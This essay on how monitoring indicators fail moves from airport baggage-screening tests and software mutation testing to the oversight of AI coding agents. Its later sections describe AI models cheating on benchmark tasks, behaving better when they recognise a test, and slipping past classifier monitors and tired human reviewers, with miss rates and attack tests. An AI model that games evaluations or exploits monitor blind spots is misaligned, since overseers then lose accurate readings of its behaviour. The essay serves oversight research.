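Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection. While a screener looks at the X-ray of a passenger's bag, the machine sometimes adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was a planted image. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

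The planted images appear on 1 to 4 per cent of bags, far more often than real threats do. This counteracts screeners' tendency to miss rare targets, gives them feedback and produces a record of each person's performance.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether that record is meaningful, using four years of data from one European airport that covered 1,199,838 planted images and 728 screeners. They compared these data with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags.

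Screeners who found more planted images also found more of the real items. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's planted-image score went with nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. But planted-image scores exceeded 90 per cent in the later years, while screeners caught the real items in 79 per cent of covert tests. The planted images were therefore useful for comparing screeners but not for estimating how many real threats they would miss.

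A reliable score also requires many planted images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 required 93 images per screener in the first half-year but 189 in the last, because by then nearly everyone scored so high that their scores differed little. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job. In the last half-year that required 324 images, and more than 80 per cent of screeners saw fewer.

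A software team can't plant hundreds of faults per person, so it should draw cautious conclusions from its results. If it plants ten and catches all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of such faults.

Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the scores rose because screeners improved or because they came to recognize the images. Each type of machine had a library of about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10 per cent of them a year.

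Planted images can also look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners 600 images from an airport's system, each with and without the planted item. In about one image in six, the item lay at an odd angle to its surroundings, such as a tilted bomb beside a neatly placed laptop and belt. The odd angle raised detection by about 6.5 percentage points. Items that seemed to pass through solid objects were no easier to find, perhaps because screeners have to spot an item before they can notice that its position is impossible.

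Without odd angles, the miss rate at that airport would have risen only from 11.7 to an estimated 12.8 per cent. The choice of bags mattered much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, the detection rate was about ten points lower. The machine chooses bags at random, but someone smuggling a bomb would probably choose a cluttered one. A dashboard team can make the same mistake by planting faults that are easy to create, such as stopping a server, when its real outages are messier.

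The scores also leave out false alarms. A screener who rejected every bag would find every planted image. The airport's system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of the rejected bags contained forbidden liquids or laptops that passengers should have taken out, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate.

If planted images are so frequent that nearly every bomb a screener sees is one, the screener may come to assume that a bag is safe once the machine reports no planted image. Buser and colleagues give this risk as a reason to keep running covert tests, which remind screeners that a threat can be real.

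### Faults planted in software

Automated tests run code and check the results, and they usually show the outcome as a green or red mark. A green mark means that no test failed, which may be because the code is right or because the tests are weak. Teams often measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. But a test can run a line of code without checking its result, just as a dashboard light can be connected to a sensor and never turn red.

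Mutation testing checks whether a program's tests can detect a mistake in its code. A tool makes a small change to a copy of the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a statement, and runs the tests on this altered copy, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the tests can't detect that mistake.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analyzes 14.7 million mutants that Google generated over about six years. When a programmer submits a change for review, Google's system shows a few mutants that the existing tests missed. The more often programmers working on a file had seen mutants, the more tests they wrote, and the fewer new mutants those tests missed. Testing did not grow in this way for files where programmers saw only coverage. Projects chose whether to take part, so some of the difference may come from the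 kind of team that volunteers.

Petrović and colleagues also checked whether these small artificial mistakes resemble real ones. They took 1,502 high-priority bugs that programmers had fixed and went back to the code from before each fix. For 1,043 of the bugs (70 per cent), the tool could plant at least one fault that the old tests missed and that the tests added with the fix caught. A programmer who had seen that planted fault earlier might have written the missing test and found the real bug too.

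This is impressive because the old tests already ran the faulty code, so coverage would not have revealed the problem. But the 70 per cent is an upper estimate of what Google's system would have prevented. For this analysis the tool made every mutant it could, while programmers normally see at most one per line and can ignore it. The limit of one per line matters less, because tests usually catch either all the mutants on a line or none of them.

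The researchers examined 50 of the bugs that had no matching mutant. For 27 of them, strengthening an existing type of mutation or adding a new one might have helped. For the other 23, the researchers couldn't think of a suitable mutation. Some of these bugs came from subtle changes in configuration, and in others the code correctly carried out the wrong plan. The valve light at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw.

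*What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, also notes that the standard mutations fail to expose certain kinds of real fault. It describes a semi-automatic way to learn more useful mutations and the situations in which to apply them. The shop's team could do something similar by hand, using its list of past outages to choose realistic faults to plant.

Planted faults can cause alert fatigue themselves. According to *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), most mutants, as these faults are called, are unproductive, and a test written to catch one may raise false alarms later. Google had generated almost 17 million mutants by then and shown programmers about 2 million. It filters out likely useless ones, shows no more than seven per file, and lets programmers mark a mutant as unhelpful. A dashboard could use the same three rules for its alerts.

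### Why a second instrument helps less than it should

A team can also allow for dead instruments by installing two for the same condition, so that either can raise the alarm. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are dead at time *t* after a test is about (*f* × *t*)². Averaged over the interval, this comes to

(*f* × *T*)² / 3

When *f* × *T* is 0.1, both instruments are dead at the same time 0.33 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for one instrument. Squaring 5 per cent gives 0.25 per cent, which is too low because the team tests both instruments on the same day. Both are therefore most likely to be dead in the same period, shortly before the next test.

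A common-cause failure can disable both at once. Let *b* be the share of an instrument's failures that come from a shared cause. Engineers treat the shared cause as one extra component that neither instrument can work without, which adds a second term:

(1 − *b*)² × (*f* × *T*)² / 3 + *b* × *f* × *T* / 2

The consultancy exida builds the formula the same way, by adding a term for the pair to a term for a single instrument. If *f* × *T* and *b* are both 0.1, the terms are 0.0027 and 0.0050, which total 0.0077. Shared causes therefore account for about two-thirds of the time when both instruments are dead, even though they cause only one failure in ten.

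| Instruments for one condition | All dead, no shared faults | All dead, 10% shared faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.33% | 0.77% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 0.52% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 0.50% |

A third instrument removes most of the risk from independent failures, and adding more after that has almost no effect. The remaining 0.5 per cent comes from the shared fault, and the team can reduce it only by testing more often or making the instruments less alike.

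The share *b* may be larger than designers expect. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest values between 11 and 20 per cent, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in an earlier industry handbook. For gas detectors, fire detectors and process transmitters, the equipment most like a dashboard's sensors, they suggest 15 per cent. These are rough averages, because the rates varied widely between installations and some had no shared failures for certain equipment.

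Copies of the same software are much worse, because they contain the same bugs and receive the same data. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the calculation to software in digital control systems for this reason. If one light is dead 5 per cent of the time, and two lights running the same code on the same feed share 80 per cent of their failures, both are dead about 4 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than having one light.

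Adding instruments also leaves fewer tests for each one. Suppose the shop has 100 conditions, one light for each, and 100 tests a year, so each light is dead about 5 per cent of the time. If every condition gets a second light, each light can be tested only once every two years. If 10 per cent of faults were shared by both lights, both would be dead 2.1 per cent of the time, still well below 5 per cent. But if more than about 46 per cent of faults were shared, both lights would be dead more often than the single light was.

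The team can avoid this by testing the two lights at different times. If it tests one light this year and the other next year, it will find a shared fault within a year, provided that whoever finds one light dead also checks the other. Lundteigen and Rausand call this staggered testing. In the table's example with two instruments, it would reduce the 0.77 per cent to about 0.42 per cent without any extra tests. It also makes a tester less likely to repeat the same mistake on both instruments.

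### Who tests the tester

A heartbeat receiver can also fail silently, and so can whatever monitors the receiver. There is always another device to check in principle, but in practice a team can stop after a step or two. One receiver can check the monitoring for all 200 lights, so testing it by hand every month takes only 12 of the team's 100 tests. If it fails as often as a light does, it is dead about 0.4 per cent of the time. A dead receiver matters only when the monitoring is dead as well, which should be very rare if the two share no power supply, network or software. Two monitors can also check each other, so that a failure goes unnoticed only if both fail together.

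Human testers are harder to check. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes covert tests of airport screening by the Transportation Security Administration. Local staff organised the tests and reported the results. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the local tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

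TSA had already suspected that the tests were not staying secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. One small airport used new recruits and staff from other agencies. Even without any cheating, a screener who recognises the tester will naturally search that bag with care, so an outsider should run some of the tests.

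GAO also found that TSA's threat image system could stop sending results without anyone at headquarters noticing. Some new X-ray machines had software problems, so staff turned the planted images off for long periods. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14 per cent of airports sent in no results. Some may have been seasonal or had no commercial flights left, but TSA had no process for checking which airports should have reported. A dashboard can show a missing result as grey only if somebody keeps a list of the results that should arrive. GAO recommended that TSA make airports submit complete data and has since marked the recommendation as implemented.

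### When testing does harm

Testing can take an instrument out of service. If each test takes *h* years, the light is unavailable for an extra *h*/*T* of the time, so testing too often reduces its overall availability. The best interval is the square root of 2*h*/*f*. For a light that fails once in ten years and a test that disables it for an hour, this is about 17 days, much shorter than the two years between tests on the shop's panel. Few teams risk testing too often for this reason.

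Mistakes during testing are a bigger problem. IEC 61508, as quoted by the German research group RVS, counts failures caused by tests as part of an instrument's unavailability. If a tester forgets to switch an alert back on after one test in 50, and nobody notices until the next test, the light is dead for an extra 2 per cent of the time, however often the team tests it. On the panel of 20 lights, this would triple the dead time from 1 to 3 per cent. A second person can check that the alert is back on, or the software can end every mute after an hour.

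Test alerts also interrupt people. The shop's 100 tests a year are few compared with its roughly 700 false alarms, but a team that tested all 200 lights every week would produce more than 10,000 red lights a year. That team should send most of its test alerts to a computer that checks whether they arrived, and alert the person on call only to test how people respond.

People learn to recognise tests by their timing as well as their appearance. If the shop always tests its payment alert at ten on Tuesdays, the person on call will soon ignore a red payment light at that hour, even when payments are failing. The team can announce a test of the instrument and ask people to confirm that the alert arrived, but a test of how people respond has to come without warning and should look like one of the shop's past outages.

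## Panels that watch AI systems

Suppose the online shop's team assigns an AI agent to fix faults on the website. An agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can edit files, run commands and change servers. The team needs to know whether the agent is behaving properly. In 2026, a panel for this purpose typically combines four kinds of indicator.

| Indicator | What it reports | When it takes a reading |
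|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or safety test | How many set tasks the model solved, or how many harmful requests it refused | Usually before release |
| Classifier on inputs and outputs | Whether text going into or out of the model looks harmful | On every message |
| Monitor of actions or written reasoning | Whether a command, or the notes the model writes as it works, suggests trouble | During each task |
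| Approval request | Whether a person agrees to an action | When the agent needs permission |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two monitors for its AI programming agent, Claude Code. A probe scans the files and web pages the agent reads for text that might hijack it, and a classifier checks riskier actions before they run. In manual mode, the agent asks a person to approve actions instead.

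Monitoring everything an agent does is expensive. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) note that running classifiers on a model's outputs can raise its running costs by more than 20 per cent. Anthropic reduced this increase from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by checking all traffic quickly and analysing only the suspicious part in depth. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to monitor most closely where an agent could do most harm, and complain that companies usually decide based on engineering budgets instead.

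Unlike the other indicators, a benchmark score is measured only once. The shop's payment light can update every minute, but a score from before a model's release stays in the table for as long as people cite it.

### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans it presents.

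The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 per cent of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve 97 per cent of them. Somebody has to show users a dangerous command and see what they do to find out whether they are paying attention.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding job. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Testers who saw it early in a session refused about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

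This is unusually direct evidence of approval fatigue, the form of alert fatigue in which people stop reading what they approve. But Anthropic ran the study to justify replacing the prompts, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for example by working faster.

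Even at face value, fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, because testers already missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session. Dangerous commands are rare, and people often miss rare targets. The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking.

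Many users turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. This can be sensible if the agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. Outside a sandbox, users who turn off the prompts because they appear too often also lose a chance to stop harmful actions.

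### Reviewers over several months

Reviewers may change over months as well as over the hours of a coding session. When an agent finishes a piece of code, it can submit a pull request, which a person approves, sends back or comments on. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, with 11,429 reviews in all. Reviewers approved 30.1 per cent in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first tenth of their reviews and the last.

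In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about all code. Approval of agents' work was also more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date, which is some evidence that the agents were not just getting better.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because reviewers left fewer comments. They argue that a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would approve more of its code but inspect it just as closely. However, reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so better code would also attract fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, and they accept that they can't rule out this explanation. Planting a few known bugs would have shown whether reviewers were inspecting the code less closely or the code had improved.

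### How much to send to a reviewer

If reviewers tire, sending them every action may be less safe than sending them fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this trade-off using 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which Turan judged to need approval or blocking. A program scored each action for risk, and the riskier ones went to a simulated reviewer.

This reviewer caught every dangerous action until it reached a set capacity. After that, its chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent.

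| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, sending every action for review let through 57 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 42 per cent at the best setting. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, and the result follows from that assumption. By his formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who works through 125 actions without rest will miss about half of them on average, whatever the actions are.

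Results from Anthropic's testers offer a rough check on the formula. Their detection rate fell from 17 to 5 per cent, a relative decline of about 70 per cent. The rate for Turan's hypothetical reviewer falls from 100 to 20 per cent, a similar relative decline of 80 per cent, but the testers started from a much lower level. Turan expected real reviewers to do worse than his, since people make mistakes even when they are fresh.

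The "best share" also depends on which actions count as dangerous. Turan labelled all 125 actions himself, then had a language model label them in the role of three different reviewers, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. A team would have to decide which actions it considers dangerous before it could look for the right number of prompts.

### Fewer prompts, more approvals

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways to interrupt people less, such as asking them to approve a whole plan or give permission for a whole session. Session-wide permission means fewer prompts, but it also widens what the agent can do unchecked. Approving plans looks more promising because Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of them, though some of those users may just have preferred another approach.

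Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. For another, a language model let some actions through and asked about the rest. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data.

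| | Asked about everything | Model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts about unrequested actions | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The middle row comes from dividing Yan's counts. The people who saw every action refused most often. They would have refused least often if they had matched their refusal rate to the share of prompts that should have been refused, as most participants did with alarms in Bliss and colleagues' experiment.

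People who had written rules may have felt protected by them, although 114 of their 140 rules just said "ask". Yan's study can't confirm this, because the three systems differed in several ways and some members of the third group joined after random assignment had ended. Some participants may also have been glad of the lounge pass, so an approval was not always a mistake. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to show much about fatigue. Still, the results are a reason not to judge an approval system by how few prompts it produces.

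### Losing the skill to judge

Rest can restore a reviewer's attention, but not a skill they have stopped practising. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears away the abilities supervision needs. A programmer who only approves an agent's code writes less of their own, gradually understands the project less well, and becomes worse at spotting a bad change.

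Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of an agent. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careless approval more likely.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while it works. They also respond to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, saying that these will help only if someone has the time and skill to read them.

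Their case for fatigue is stronger than their case for lost skills. Much of their evidence on skills comes from other kinds of automation, from people writing essays with AI, and from programmers' accounts of their own work. This evidence makes a decline in skills plausible, but doesn't show how fast it happens to people who supervise agents.

### A classifier in the reviewer's place

Anthropic's solution is to let a classifier make most of the decisions. In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and did no worse in longer sessions.

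Anthropic has also published error rates for an earlier version, which works in two stages. A quick filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower check reconsiders only what the filter flagged. The last row of the table assumes that one action in 500 is dangerous.

| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
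| Blocks that are correct | 2% | 29% |

The slower check makes a block far more believable, but the classifier then misses more than twice as many dangerous actions. This is the usual trade-off between false alarms and false greens, except that most false alarms here don't tire anyone. When the classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way, which uses only a little computing time. Sometimes the agent asks the user for permission instead, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals. A designer could still tolerate more false alarms here than on a panel that people have to watch.

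The 17 per cent comes from only 52 real actions, so the true figure could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Other tests of the classifier gave very different results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added artificial attacks to records of real coding work. Another test used 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, according to a second-hand report in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

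| Test cases | Missed by the classifier |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic had made improvements | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous situations | 81% |

The range probably comes mostly from the choice of cases, although the tests also used different versions of the classifier. People also disagree about ambiguous cases, so the 81 per cent partly reflects the testers' own judgements. A detection rate means little unless the panel also shows what the monitor had to detect. Anthropic itself advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

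### Benchmarks with faulty answers

Benchmarks may look more objective than a tired reviewer, but in 2026 auditors found serious faults in several of the best known.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and a model's solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's automated tests. By early 2026, the best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. These scores seemed to show that models could solve four-fifths of such problems and that progress on the rest was slow.

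OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that nobody had requested.

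If those 82 problems were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best models were already scoring close to that, so the slowdown may have been due more to the test than to the models.

The benchmark also had the opposite fault. Its problems come from public code that developers use to train models, and every model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, about as much as the whole six-month rise in scores, although nobody has shown that the rise came from them.

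The tests marked some correct work as wrong and counted some remembered answers as skill. The first error lowers the score and the second raises it, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which is larger. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later audited the replacement and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too.

Errors in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, mostly made models look weaker than they were. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch eventually corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so 42 per cent of the original 350 had errors. Some of the models' apparent failures were therefore mistakes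 in the benchmark. Scores rose for all models after the correction, but their ranking stayed much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version was therefore better for comparing models than for judging how good any of them was.

A test that rejects correct answers is especially problematic on a safety panel because it can make a capable model look too weak to be dangerous. Developers use capability tests to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards, so a low score acts as a green indicator.

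In the third case, the result depended on scoring. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of work) to over 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

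A chart with only the higher figure would have suggested an enormous leap in ability, even though a run that succeeds by cheating doesn't show that the model can do the task. Counting that run as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. METR's range is more informative than either figure alone because it shows that the estimate depends mostly on how runs that cheat are scored.

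These faults lasted partly because a model that fails a faulty problem looks weak. SWE-bench Verified itself came from an earlier review, in which three experts checked each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It helps to inspect any problem that good models keep failing, which is how OpenAI chose the 138 it reviewed.

### When the system recognises a test

An AI system might behave differently when it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its safety results will be false greens. Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while the tests lasted.

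OpenAI's audit includes a small sign of this ability: while working on a benchmark problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This is harmless in a programming test, where the aim is to pass anyway, but in a safety test it would give reason to doubt a good result.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models read a mixture of transcripts from both and judged which were which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Those models are now old, and later ones may well do better.

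A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic looked for such a change in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. About 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit contained remarks by the model that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to this recognition, some kinds of bad behaviour became somewhat more common, so the test results had probably made the model look a little better than it was.

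Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well in those. The tests will then show a misbehaviour rate of

*m* × (1 − *r*)

If *m* is 1 per cent and *r* is 80 per cent, the tests show 0.2 per cent. Running ten times as many tests makes that estimate more precise but no closer to 1 per cent. Fifty safety tests in the same recognisable style can all mislead for the same reason, as can 50 dashboard lights that depend on one frozen feed.

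Testers can look for remarks about tests in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without saying so there. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research showing that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove a model's actions. The number of remarks is therefore only the minimum number of times the model recognised a test. A developer can still publish it beside each safety result, so that readers know at least how many good results to discount.

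Examining real use avoids the problem because there is no test for the AI system to recognise, but nobody knows in advance which sessions contain something bad.

### Monitors that miss the same things

Many AI monitors are themselves language models, and some come from the same company as the model they watch. A monitor and the model it watches may have learned from similar data and so make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two models that both get a question wrong often give the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as models improved.

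Neither result shows how often two monitors will miss the same dangerous action. A monitor either flags an action or doesn't, so any two monitors that miss it have given the same wrong answer. The team needs to know how often one monitor catches what the other misses.

Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked 800 commands that a human tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The number of commands that both allowed and the number that both blocked can be found by subtraction.

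| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. If their errors were independent, the two shares would be about the same. Testers helped least with the commands the classifier missed, presumably because some commands are hard for both to recognise as harmful. Using both together would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Six cases are very few, and attentive experts would surely have caught more than these testers did.

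A monitor can also make the same mistake as the agent it watches. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Overeager agents misread their instructions in much the same way.

Giving monitors different information may reduce this overlap. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may catch different problems. The team would still have to measure how often the two monitors miss the same cases.

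Shared blind spots can also distort an evaluation of the monitor. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those that used the classifier. However, a model graded the sessions, and if it overlooks the same harm as the classifier, that harm isn't counted and the classifier looks better than it is. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

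### Checking the monitors

The most direct check on reviewers is to plant known bad cases, as airports do with baggage screeners. Mitchell and colleagues propose this for people who supervise AI agents. A reviewer who misses a planted error might get a break, a different task or training. They also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers stop asking questions when the stakes rise.

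They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to score well. A reviewer who knows that managers count refusals can refuse more. Planted cases are a better measure than refusals, provided the team also counts how many harmless actions each reviewer rejects.

A planted case tests a monitor only if it reaches the monitor. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run 72 hidden attacks ten times each against agents using Anthropic's classifier and its other safeguards. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. Without those safeguards, only 0.09 per cent had succeeded, or about two of 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720. The perfect score is therefore very weak evidence about the safeguards, because the models resisted almost every attack without them.

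The people who improve a monitor should not see all the planted cases. Apollo Research withheld a second set of attacks from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. The new catches suggest that the improvement extended to unfamiliar attacks, but the new misses are a good reason to repeat old tests after every upgrade.

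Results also go out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of two companies' agents that were publicly available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer. A panel should therefore show the date of the last test and the version tested.

For the shop's agent, the panel might look like this, with invented figures:

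| Monitor | Current state | Planted cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | Green | 41 of 50 | 2 of 500 | 3 October, current version |
| Agent's written reasoning | Green | Not measured | Not measured | Never |
| Human approvals | Green | 2 of 12 | 1 of 200 | 1 September |
| Messages to customers | No data since 9.40 | 46 of 50 | 5 of 500 | 3 October, previous version |

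An ordinary panel would show the first three rows as identical green lights. Here the team can see that the action monitor deserves some trust, that its reviewers catch very little, and that nobody knows whether the reasoning monitor works. The panel has to display "Not measured" because people easily mistake an empty space for a pass.

The same applies to benchmarks. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it explained why. If a developer drops a test without explanation, a reader comparing two releases may not notice that it is missing. The developer could keep the old row, mark it "no longer measured" and give the reason.

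Anthropic is unusually open about its classifier, publishing the classifier's misses as well as its successes. But all these figures concern a single product, and most come from the company that sells it. Outsiders can't repeat a test on cases they haven't seen, and a company that published every case would soon be testing its monitor on familiar examples. An outside institute could keep the cases secret, test each new version and publish dated results.
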